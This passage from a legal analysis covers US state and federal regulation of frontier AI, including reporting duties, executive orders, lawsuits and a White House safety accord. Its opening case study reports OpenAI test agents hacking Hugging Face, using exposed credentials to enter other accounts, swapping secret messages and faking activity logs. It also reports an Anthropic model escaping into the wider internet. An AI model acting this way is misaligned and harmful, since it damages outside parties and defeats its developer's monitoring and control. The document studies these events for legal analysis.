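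Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI found no other compromise of comparable scale, but found that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The models had also entered a few more accounts during other evaluations.

OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study what the models had done, and the groups published their findings in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

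OpenAI limited that study to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings are therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI knew and when.

### Applying the definition

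Only California's law was in force in July, but New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the analysis would also apply to a similar event there from 2027. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident differently, so it needs a separate analysis.

The intrusion clearly doesn't fall under the categories that require harm, because there were no known injuries and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The loss-of-control category doesn't apply either, because under the state laws a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The phrase does fit what happened, though. Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, called the hack a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". He also said that no human was in the loop and that the incident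 caused real-world harm.

That leaves the deception category, which requires a report only if the incident meets every element. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered each one open to doubt.

They thought the models might have deceived their developer, since the models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they also saw a more innocent explanation, that the models simply used every means available to solve the task. Deception is hard to define for a machine, particularly if it depends on intent, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

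The August findings weaken the innocent reading considerably. An agent does not need to falsify its logs to solve a cybersecurity problem, and a developer relies on logs to see what its models have done. OpenAI could still argue that faking a log to pass a test is different from faking one "to subvert" its monitoring, the purpose the definition requires. But on the public evidence, this element now looks more likely than not to have been met.

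The next element excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED concluded that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, which fits the text better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit skill at hacking assigned targets. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the design did not include an attack on a real company.

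KQED describes an earlier test, in April, that shows what the exclusion is for. A researcher asked Mythos, an Anthropic model then at an early stage, to escape from a closed system and report back, and it did. If the model had used deception to get out, Anthropic could fairly say it had asked for that result. But Mythos then reached the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested, and the case for applying the exclusion to that part would be much weaker. OpenAI's case more closely resembles this unrequested part of the test.

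The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability makes a model's actions potentially more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. This incident injured nobody and cost relatively little, and they consider it far removed from an event that kills dozens of people or does a billion dollars in damage.

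There is also a reasonable case that the intrusion counted. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. OpenAI itself called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that it implied the "theoretical capabilities" seen in tests apply in real-world settings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that there were now enough data points to show a trend toward models that could plausibly do serious harm. A similar group of agents with a more destructive goal or a more fragile target might have done far more damage.

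The laws don't give a baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and much depends on which one is used. If officials compare the risk with what they believed before the incident, the intrusion probably qualifies, because it showed that a developer's models could escape and attack an outside party without anyone intending it. If they ask whether the intrusion itself made a catastrophe more likely, it probably doesn't qualify. The word "demonstrates" fits the first approach a little better, since an event can demonstrate a risk without creating it, but a court could adopt either approach.

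Requiring all these elements together narrows the category of reportable incidents, even when each element is likely. If deception, increased risk and the absence of an applicable exclusion each had an independent 70% chance of holding, a developer would have to report only about a third of the time. Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that officials often need more information to tell whether a model deceived anyone or whether the public is in greater danger. Incident reports are supposed to supply that information, but these laws require a report only after the developer has reached a conclusion on those questions.

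### California's conclusion

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. It is unclear from that remark which of the law's criteria the hack failed to meet. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

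The spokesperson's point is fair for ordinary security problems that have nothing to do with a company's models, such as a hack of its payroll system. But in this case a company's models carried out the attack without any human direction, which is close to the kind of event the Legislature had in mind when it listed autonomous cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks.

Snow's answer also came before METR and Redwood Research published the evidence of hidden messages and faked logs. It may have been reasonable given what was public in early August, and Cal OES could reach a different conclusion now. The agency's view isn't binding. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a court would decide what the definition means.

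If the incident had been reportable, the parties would have argued about the deadline. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. The latest plausible date of discovery is July 21, when OpenAI made its public statement, which would have made a California report due by August 5. If the activity that OpenAI detected in May was a critical safety incident, the report would have been due by mid-June, before the period that the outside researchers examined.

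A mandatory report to California would probably have contained less information than OpenAI made public on July 21. The company disclosed the purpose of the test, the models it had used and a rough sequence of events, while SB 53 requires little more than a date, a summary and the reasons the incident qualifies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reports. The state may therefore have missed little information here because of the gap in the law.

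The gap matters more when a company prefers not to disclose an incident. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers might have had failures they had not disclosed. By early September, Meta had disclosed an incident too. Reuters also linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

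At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance with incident reporting is hard for outsiders to judge, because when a company files nothing, the public record looks the same whether it had no qualifying incident, interpreted the definition narrowly or broke the law.

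### Newsom's executive order

Governor Newsom responded on September 18 with an executive order. The intrusion had revived the argument over his veto of SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and its successor, SB 53, told KQED in July that the newer law was "meaningful and impactful". He later told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because it gave the state several ways to act. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but SB 53 does lack the earlier bill's audit and shutdown requirements. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

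California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) begins that update but does not itself change any developer's duties. Newsom issued it under the governor's general constitutional and statutory authority, which lets him direct state agencies, but only new legislation can rewrite SB 53's definition. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the state.

Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. One item, which bears directly on the Hugging Face case, required the agency to consider updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large frontier developers had recently reported. Newsom was in effect conceding that the existing definition had missed them. He also asked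 about placing outside verifiers in developers' labs, having them check safety protocols and transparency reports, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

Other parts of the order have a firmer basis because they carry out statutes that Newsom signed earlier in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The agency must publish application criteria for the verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and complete the first stage of the registry by December 1.

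The recommendations came out on November 18. They include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are still proposals, so an identical incident today would fall under the same definition that applied to OpenAI in July.

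### The attorneys general

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate the incident even if no AI law required it to be reported, because attorneys general can investigate possible violations of general laws, such as those on consumer protection. His investigation was public by early September, before Newsom's order. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He added that he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

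Bonta also has leverage specific to OpenAI. He was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and OpenAI signed a binding agreement as part of that process. The agreement's security commitments include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. If the committee failed to do its job before or during the test, Bonta might have a claim under the agreement even if OpenAI complied fully with SB 53.

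The investigation led to the lawsuit Bonta filed in November and has already produced information that the reporting rule did not, including the state's count of escapes in tests. An attorney general can use a subpoena to demand documents and explanations, whereas an SB 53 report contains only what the developer chooses to put in a short statement. But an attorney general has to know about a problem before investigating it, and in this case Hugging Face and OpenAI had both announced it.

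In August, a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency about the intrusion. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the cause as an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, but according to OpenAI, the model was for internal use only. The difference matters legally because only a release triggers SB 53's transparency report.

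Alabama, a member of the coalition, went further on August 24, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to OpenAI over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Alabama has no frontier AI law like California's SB 53, and SB 53 gives Alabama officials no right to see reports filed with California. Even if OpenAI had filed one, Marshall would have had to rely on California to share it or get the facts from the company directly.

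## What can states and the president do without a new act of Congress?

Alabama could investigate OpenAI without a frontier AI law because American states don't need specific permission to protect their residents. The US Constitution leaves them a general authority over health, safety and consumer protection, called the *police power*. States have used it to require vaccinations, license doctors and inspect elevators. The federal government has no equivalent, and a president needs authority from either an act of Congress or the Constitution itself.

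Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so a company that wants a court to strike down a state law on them has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an older federal law. The main constitutional objections concern interstate commerce, compelled speech and foreign affairs. These objections apply differently to a safety protocol, which a company must publish and follow, than to an incident report, which it files confidentially with a state office.

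### Interstate commerce

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Under this rule, the *dormant Commerce Clause*, courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. The frontier laws don't favor local businesses. California's SB 53, for example, falls heavily on the state's own industry, because several of the leading developers are based there.

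A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike must still pass the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). It fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits, so the state wins a close case. In *Pike*, an Arizona official had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of trucking them 31 miles to its packing plant in California. The Supreme Court struck down the order, which would have required the company to build a new plant for about $200,000 just so the melons would carry Arizona's name.

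The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws over their effects outside the state in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians import nearly all their pork, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina bore most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control business conduct elsewhere. All nine justices declined to adopt a general rule against state laws with outside effects, and a majority dismissed the suit.

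The justices disagreed about *Pike*, however. Three thought judges couldn't weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs, while six thought the balancing test was still usable. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and the producers lost only because one of those five, Justice Barrett, also thought the costs and benefits were impossible to compare. A court might find that comparison easier if a law were meant to prevent deaths. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, accepts that the Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine but argues that it is "far from dormant" and that some recent state AI proposals are vulnerable to it.

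SB 53's requirement to write a protocol looks fairly safe under *Pike*, because courts applying that test ask whether a law's burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and the burden here is small. Writing a protocol takes staff time, but the requirement doesn't stop a model from crossing a state line or dictate how a company builds it. The company chooses its own thresholds and can use the same document in every state. The benefit is harder to prove, because a protocol that a company writes for itself may prevent nothing, but the state doesn't have to prove that its law works well.

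Incident reports are even less of a burden, since a company files one only after something has gone wrong. California also has an obvious local reason to want early notice of a danger. Differing state deadlines are a nuisance, but a company can meet them all by filing everywhere within 72 hours. The cases that states have lost tend to involve rules from different states that companies could not follow at the same time. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver going from one state to the other would have had to stop and change them.

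New York and Illinois take a somewhat larger legal risk by requiring registration, although states routinely make companies register before doing business. A state law is more vulnerable if it covers a model with no connection to the state. New York's law requires such a connection, but SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California could not make sellers pay artists a royalty on art sales in other states. Whether that decision survives *Ross* is debatable. A developer that trained a model in Texas and kept it from Californians could still make a similar argument against SB 53, but the argument would protect few companies, since the leading developers all want customers in California.

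The November 2026 proposals from California's agencies would be harder to defend. A state's order to shut down a model in an emergency would probably cut off customers in the other 49 states too, unless the company could switch the model off only for that state's customers. If California required a safeguard that New York prohibited, companies would face conflicting state rules, as in the mudguard case. A state law that requires companies to provide information is therefore easier to defend than one that determines what the whole country may use.

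### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A developer can argue that a state forces it to speak by requiring it to publish a risk assessment. The outcome depends mostly on which legal test the court chooses.

The test most favorable to states comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Under the test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, also accept other public interests, such as health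 and safety, as reasons for requiring disclosure. In 2009 the appeals court that covers New York used this test to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited states' power to compel disclosures. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost services available from the state, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. The Court also blocked a separate notice requirement for unlicensed centers, in part because the harm California cited was "purely hypothetical".

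If *Zauderer* does not apply and the speech is not commercial, a court usually applies *strict scrutiny*. The state must then show that the law is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail. California lost under this test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a challenge to its requirement that large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement forced companies to take positions on contested political questions, and California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce it.

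SB 53's protocol requirement differs from the social media law in ways that help California. The developer writes about its own product, chooses its own thresholds and is free to conclude that its models pose little danger. But the law also requires it to discuss "catastrophic risk", a category the Legislature chose. Some people in the industry regard such risks as science fiction, and a company that agrees could argue that the state is forcing it to treat a disputed theory as a serious possibility. If a challenger calls autonomous cyberattacks hypothetical, California can now point to the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened after the law passed, although it was not a catastrophe.

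The risk summaries in a transparency report are probably more vulnerable than the protocol, because they require a judgment about danger as well as a description of what the company does. Similarly, California's SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the state from enforcing SB 261 while business groups appealed, but declined to block a companion law requiring companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. The court didn't explain the difference in a full opinion, but one plausible reason is that measured emissions are easier to call factual than forecasts of risk.

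If a court struck down the duty to publish, the duty to have a protocol and follow it might survive, because requiring safety precautions regulates conduct rather than speech. The state could also replace publication with confidential filing. Officials would then be about as well informed as before, but there would be none of the public scrutiny that led to the first complaints about OpenAI's compliance.

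Incident reporting requirements are the easiest to defend in court because the reports are mostly factual and governments collect similar ones from employers, airlines and drug companies. Keeping the reports confidential also means that a company doesn't have to tell its customers anything it disagrees with.

Confidentiality isn't a complete defense against a First Amendment challenge, though. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The assessments were confidential, but the court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies measure children's exposure to speech that the state disliked. The court said that a duty to measure and report other risks of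 a service might have been acceptable.

This reasoning favors SB 53 on cyberattacks and loss of control, because those are things a model does. A challenger would have a stronger argument on weapons, because a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen produces only words. A court that treated those words as protected speech might see a parallel with the children's law. California would reply that expert help with building a weapon is very different from content that might upset a child, and most judges would probably agree. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use and the part of an incident report where the company must say why the event qualifies raise the same issue.

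### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most relevant ruling so far concerns a different California disclosure law, AB 2013. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that addresses twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

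xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, IAPP (2026) reports. The Fifth Amendment matters here because it bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can count as property.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to prove a violation of its free-speech rights or any other part of the Constitution (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). According to Mondaq (2026), Bernal held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, which is narrower than finding the law constitutional.

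xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a brief supporting California on the free-speech claim, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also asked the court to uphold Bernal's ruling, in a brief that the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes.

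If California wins on appeal, the ruling would only partly help SB 53, because the case concerns facts about what a company trained its model on, while SB 53 also covers forecasts of catastrophe, which are judgments. If the state loses on free speech grounds, that would be a bad sign for transparency reports and perhaps for published protocols. A loss limited to trade secrets would matter less, because SB 53 lets developers redact them. None of these outcomes would bind courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other federal circuits. Unless the Supreme Court steps in, judges could uphold one state's frontier law and strike down nearly identical wording in another's.

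### National security and foreign affairs

States can regulate a domestic company whose product matters to national security, as they do when they apply workplace safety rules at a shipyard. This is true even though some of the subjects the state laws cover seem federal, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights by foreign spies. A state law becomes a problem when it interferes with a foreign policy that the president has actually adopted.

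The leading case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), concerned a disclosure law. California had required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect unpaid claims. But the president had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that encouraged insurers to settle such claims through a voluntary international commission. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by a vote of 5 to 4, holding that it clearly conflicted with this policy.

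The Supreme Court let a president's foreign policy override a state's reporting requirement, even though Congress had not barred states from imposing one. But that policy rested on formal agreements with other countries about settling claims against foreigners, an area where presidents have acted with Congress's tolerance for about two centuries. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court emphasized that this tradition is narrow and refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's criminal procedure.

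No comparable international agreement exists for the state laws' protocols or incident reports to obstruct. Courts would have trouble finding a clear conflict between the general policy goal of beating China in AI and a two-page report to California officials. Published protocols could help foreign spies, which is presumably why SB 53 lets companies redact for national security. A clearer conflict could arise if, for instance, the president agreed with other governments to exchange incident reports under strict secrecy and a state published details of the same incidents. The state's law would then be open to a preemption challenge under *Garamendi*.

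### The December 2025 executive order

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the executive order on state AI laws that President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025. In it, Trump objects to "50 discordant" state standards and commits the administration to a "minimally burdensome" national one. The order did not and could not suspend any state law. Under the Constitution, the federal law that overrides state law is the Constitution itself, acts of Congress and treaties. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it can affect a state law only if those officials use a power that Congress or the Constitution has given them, such as by writing a regulation that Congress authorized. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025)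 advised companies a week after the signing.

What Trump could do was set federal agencies to work against the state laws. He gave out five main tasks, and only the Justice Department finished on time. WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, published a progress report by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom on June 22, which is the basis for most of this table:

| Agency | Task | Result |
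|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | Created on January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11 | Not published as of June 22 |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some federal broadband money | No notice issued as of June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | Still waiting for the Commerce list as of June 22 |
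| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" | Draft published in July 2026 |

The FCC's task is the most relevant to the frontier laws, since a national disclosure standard could replace the state rules on protocols and reports. The order gives the FCC 90 days to start after Commerce publishes its list, so the delay at Commerce held up both agencies. The FCC would also need a statute that lets it regulate AI models. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this extends to a developer's risk assessments.

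Frontier laws could well end up on the Commerce Department's list, because Trump told the department to include laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. In February, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy wrote to the commerce secretary to raise concerns about New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reports that they wanted both laws on the list.

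A state whose law is on the list could lose federal money, though the listing would not invalidate the law. The order covers part of a broadband program worth billions of dollars. It also tells every agency to consider whether it can withhold discretionary grants from a state unless the state promises not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. A state that made this promise would have to stop enforcing its law even if no court had found anything wrong with it.

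States could challenge the conditions in court. Congress may attach conditions to federal money if they are clear, related to the purpose of the spending and not so harsh that a state has no real choice. An agency can add only the conditions that Congress allows. A state would argue that New York's rules on AI safety protocols are unrelated to laying fiber-optic cable, and the administration would have to show a connection in the broadband statute. The order partly accounts for this objection, since it bars states from the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

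The FTC's draft has little bearing on the frontier laws. The agency enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it proposes to treat a hidden ideological slant in a model's answers as deception. The draft carries out the president's directive, and comments were due on July 31 (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC wrote in its announcement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

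SB 53 does not require any model to change its answers, so a conflict would be hard to find even under the FTC's theory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, disputes that theory and told the commission that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF also argued that the draft policy statement violates the First Amendment by letting a federal agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. A policy statement announces how an agency plans to use its powers, so a judge would still have to decide whether the underlying statute overrides a state's law.

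### The lawsuits that followed

The Justice Department first went to court over a state AI law in Colorado. The state's AI Act targeted discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. It therefore had little in common with a frontier AI law, although it also required disclosures and reports. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, making free-speech and interstate-commerce claims, among others, and the department joined the case on April 24.

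The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and by allowing discrimination that promotes diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It didn't argue that the act burdened interstate commerce, the first ground Trump had listed in the order. This choice matters for the frontier laws because a federal civil rights statute gives the attorney general a right to join private equal-protection suits about race, sex, religion or national origin. SB 53 treats companies differently because of their computing power and revenue, so the attorney general almost certainly couldn't use that right to join a suit against it.

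Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined the suit, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, though Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not respond when asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work. Since Colorado had already agreed to a pause, the order is weak evidence of how a judge would rule on the constitutional claims. The political effect was greater, because Colorado's lawmakers replaced the act with a narrower one.

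In August the Justice Department sided with xAI again, in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This time it filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its opinion without becoming a party.

A year after Trump signed the order, the federal government appears not to have sued over California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier law. This may be partly because the department has so far relied on a private company to sue first. Jung expects it to have more difficulty in cases it brings alone. For example, it could not easily assert a developer's free-speech rights. A frontier developer would make a better plaintiff, but suing over a duty to publish safety plans would be awkward for a company that tells customers it takes safety seriously. xAI, which has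 sued over all three of the other state laws, is the most obvious candidate.

The order may still have discouraged some legislators. Tech Policy Press (2026) concluded in a mid-year review that federal pressure might have reduced the number of states enacting AI regulation but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws. New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after Trump signed the order.

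### What a president can demand from developers

A president can ask developers for safety information, and in one case a president compelled them to provide it. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. The act also lets the president demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Biden used that power to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the same threshold.

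The companies had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from sabotage and theft;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Biden's requirements let the federal government learn about a model before training had finished, while SB 53 requires a transparency report only on release. Companies also had to hand over test results, where SB 53 accepts a summary. But Biden did not require them to publish a safety protocol, follow one or report incidents as they happened.

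The demand was enforceable because the Defense Production Act punishes anyone who willfully refuses to provide required information with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law about wartime production to cover the general supervision of AI, and no court settled the question before the demand ended. The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, because Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to require regular quarterly reports but had not finished the regulation by then.

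A later president could revive it just as quickly, provided that Congress keeps renewing the act. Such a federal demand would not by itself override the state laws, since a company can report to both the federal government and California about the same model. But if an agency issued an equivalent rule on incidents, California could choose to accept it under its federal reciprocity clause, which covers federal regulations and guidance. This is one way the executive branch could unify incident reporting without a new act of Congress, though it would need the states' consent.

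Since then the Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. In mid-2026 it ordered reviews of AI models in which developers can choose to take part. Declining breaks no law, and the government can't fine a company or block a release merely for refusing. Developers that take part may stay silent about a bad test result if no one asks, but they may not lie about it. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even when the speaker had no obligation to talk to the agency.

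### The White House accord

The most prominent of the voluntary arrangements is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The September text had no deadlines. The companies accepted some on December 3, after meeting the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

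| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

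If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. But they have promised only to hire an auditor by the end of December, and Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Illinois, by contrast, will require a completed audit and a published summary every year. The last commitment is also weak, since a company that tries and fails to arrange a board meeting has arguably kept it.

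Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but her concern is reasonable. An audit's value depends on who conducts it and what standard they use, and under the accord the companies will set their own minimum standards in January.

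The pledges are voluntary, so missing a deadline has no legal penalty, but a public promise can create some liability. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had examined its models when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, and so could a state attorney general under state consumer law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on what the company told the public about its safety practices. Meta, or any other company with public shareholders, could also face a securities suit over a false claim about safety controls. In each case the company would be liable for misleading people, so there would be little to sue over if it openly announced that it had changed its mind about the audit.

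Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force. It could write similar terms into federal contracts, which would bind companies that want to sell to the government. To bind every developer, it would need a new statute or an existing one that courts agree is broad enough. Prosecutors can also use existing law against developers. In November the Justice Department created a second AI task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. But prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law, and they have no general power to make a developer write a safety protocol.

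The accord also covers a different set of companies from the state laws. Microsoft, which Brookings says SB 53 probably covers, did not sign, while Nvidia, which is best known for making chips, did. None of the five December commitments requires companies to report incidents, so if another test like OpenAI's went wrong in January 2027, the signatories' only specific reporting duties to a US government would come from the states.

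## What would the bills in Congress require, and which state rules would they displace?

Congress could pass an ordinary statute to give the federal government the incident reports it now lacks. It could also use that statute to decide whether California, New York and Illinois may keep collecting their own. The leading House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of the three state laws with a stricter federal version but leave gaps.

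### The limits on Congress

Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers frontier models, which companies sell nationwide over the internet. A federal law would also avoid challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, which restricts only states. But the First Amendment binds Congress as much as it binds California, so a developer could make the same compelled-speech argument against a federal duty to publish risk assessments.

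Congress can't order state officials to run a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local sheriffs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. By the same reasoning, Congress could invite California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review incident reports for the federal government, but could not require it to.

A preemption clause must also rest on a federal law that regulates private parties, not one that only gives orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. A clause attached to federal duties for AI developers should meet this requirement. A ban on state AI laws without such duties would be easier to challenge, though Congress did something similar in 1978, when it deregulated airline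 fares and barred states from regulating them.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Unlike the moratorium, the main proposals of 2026 include federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

### Three sizes of developer

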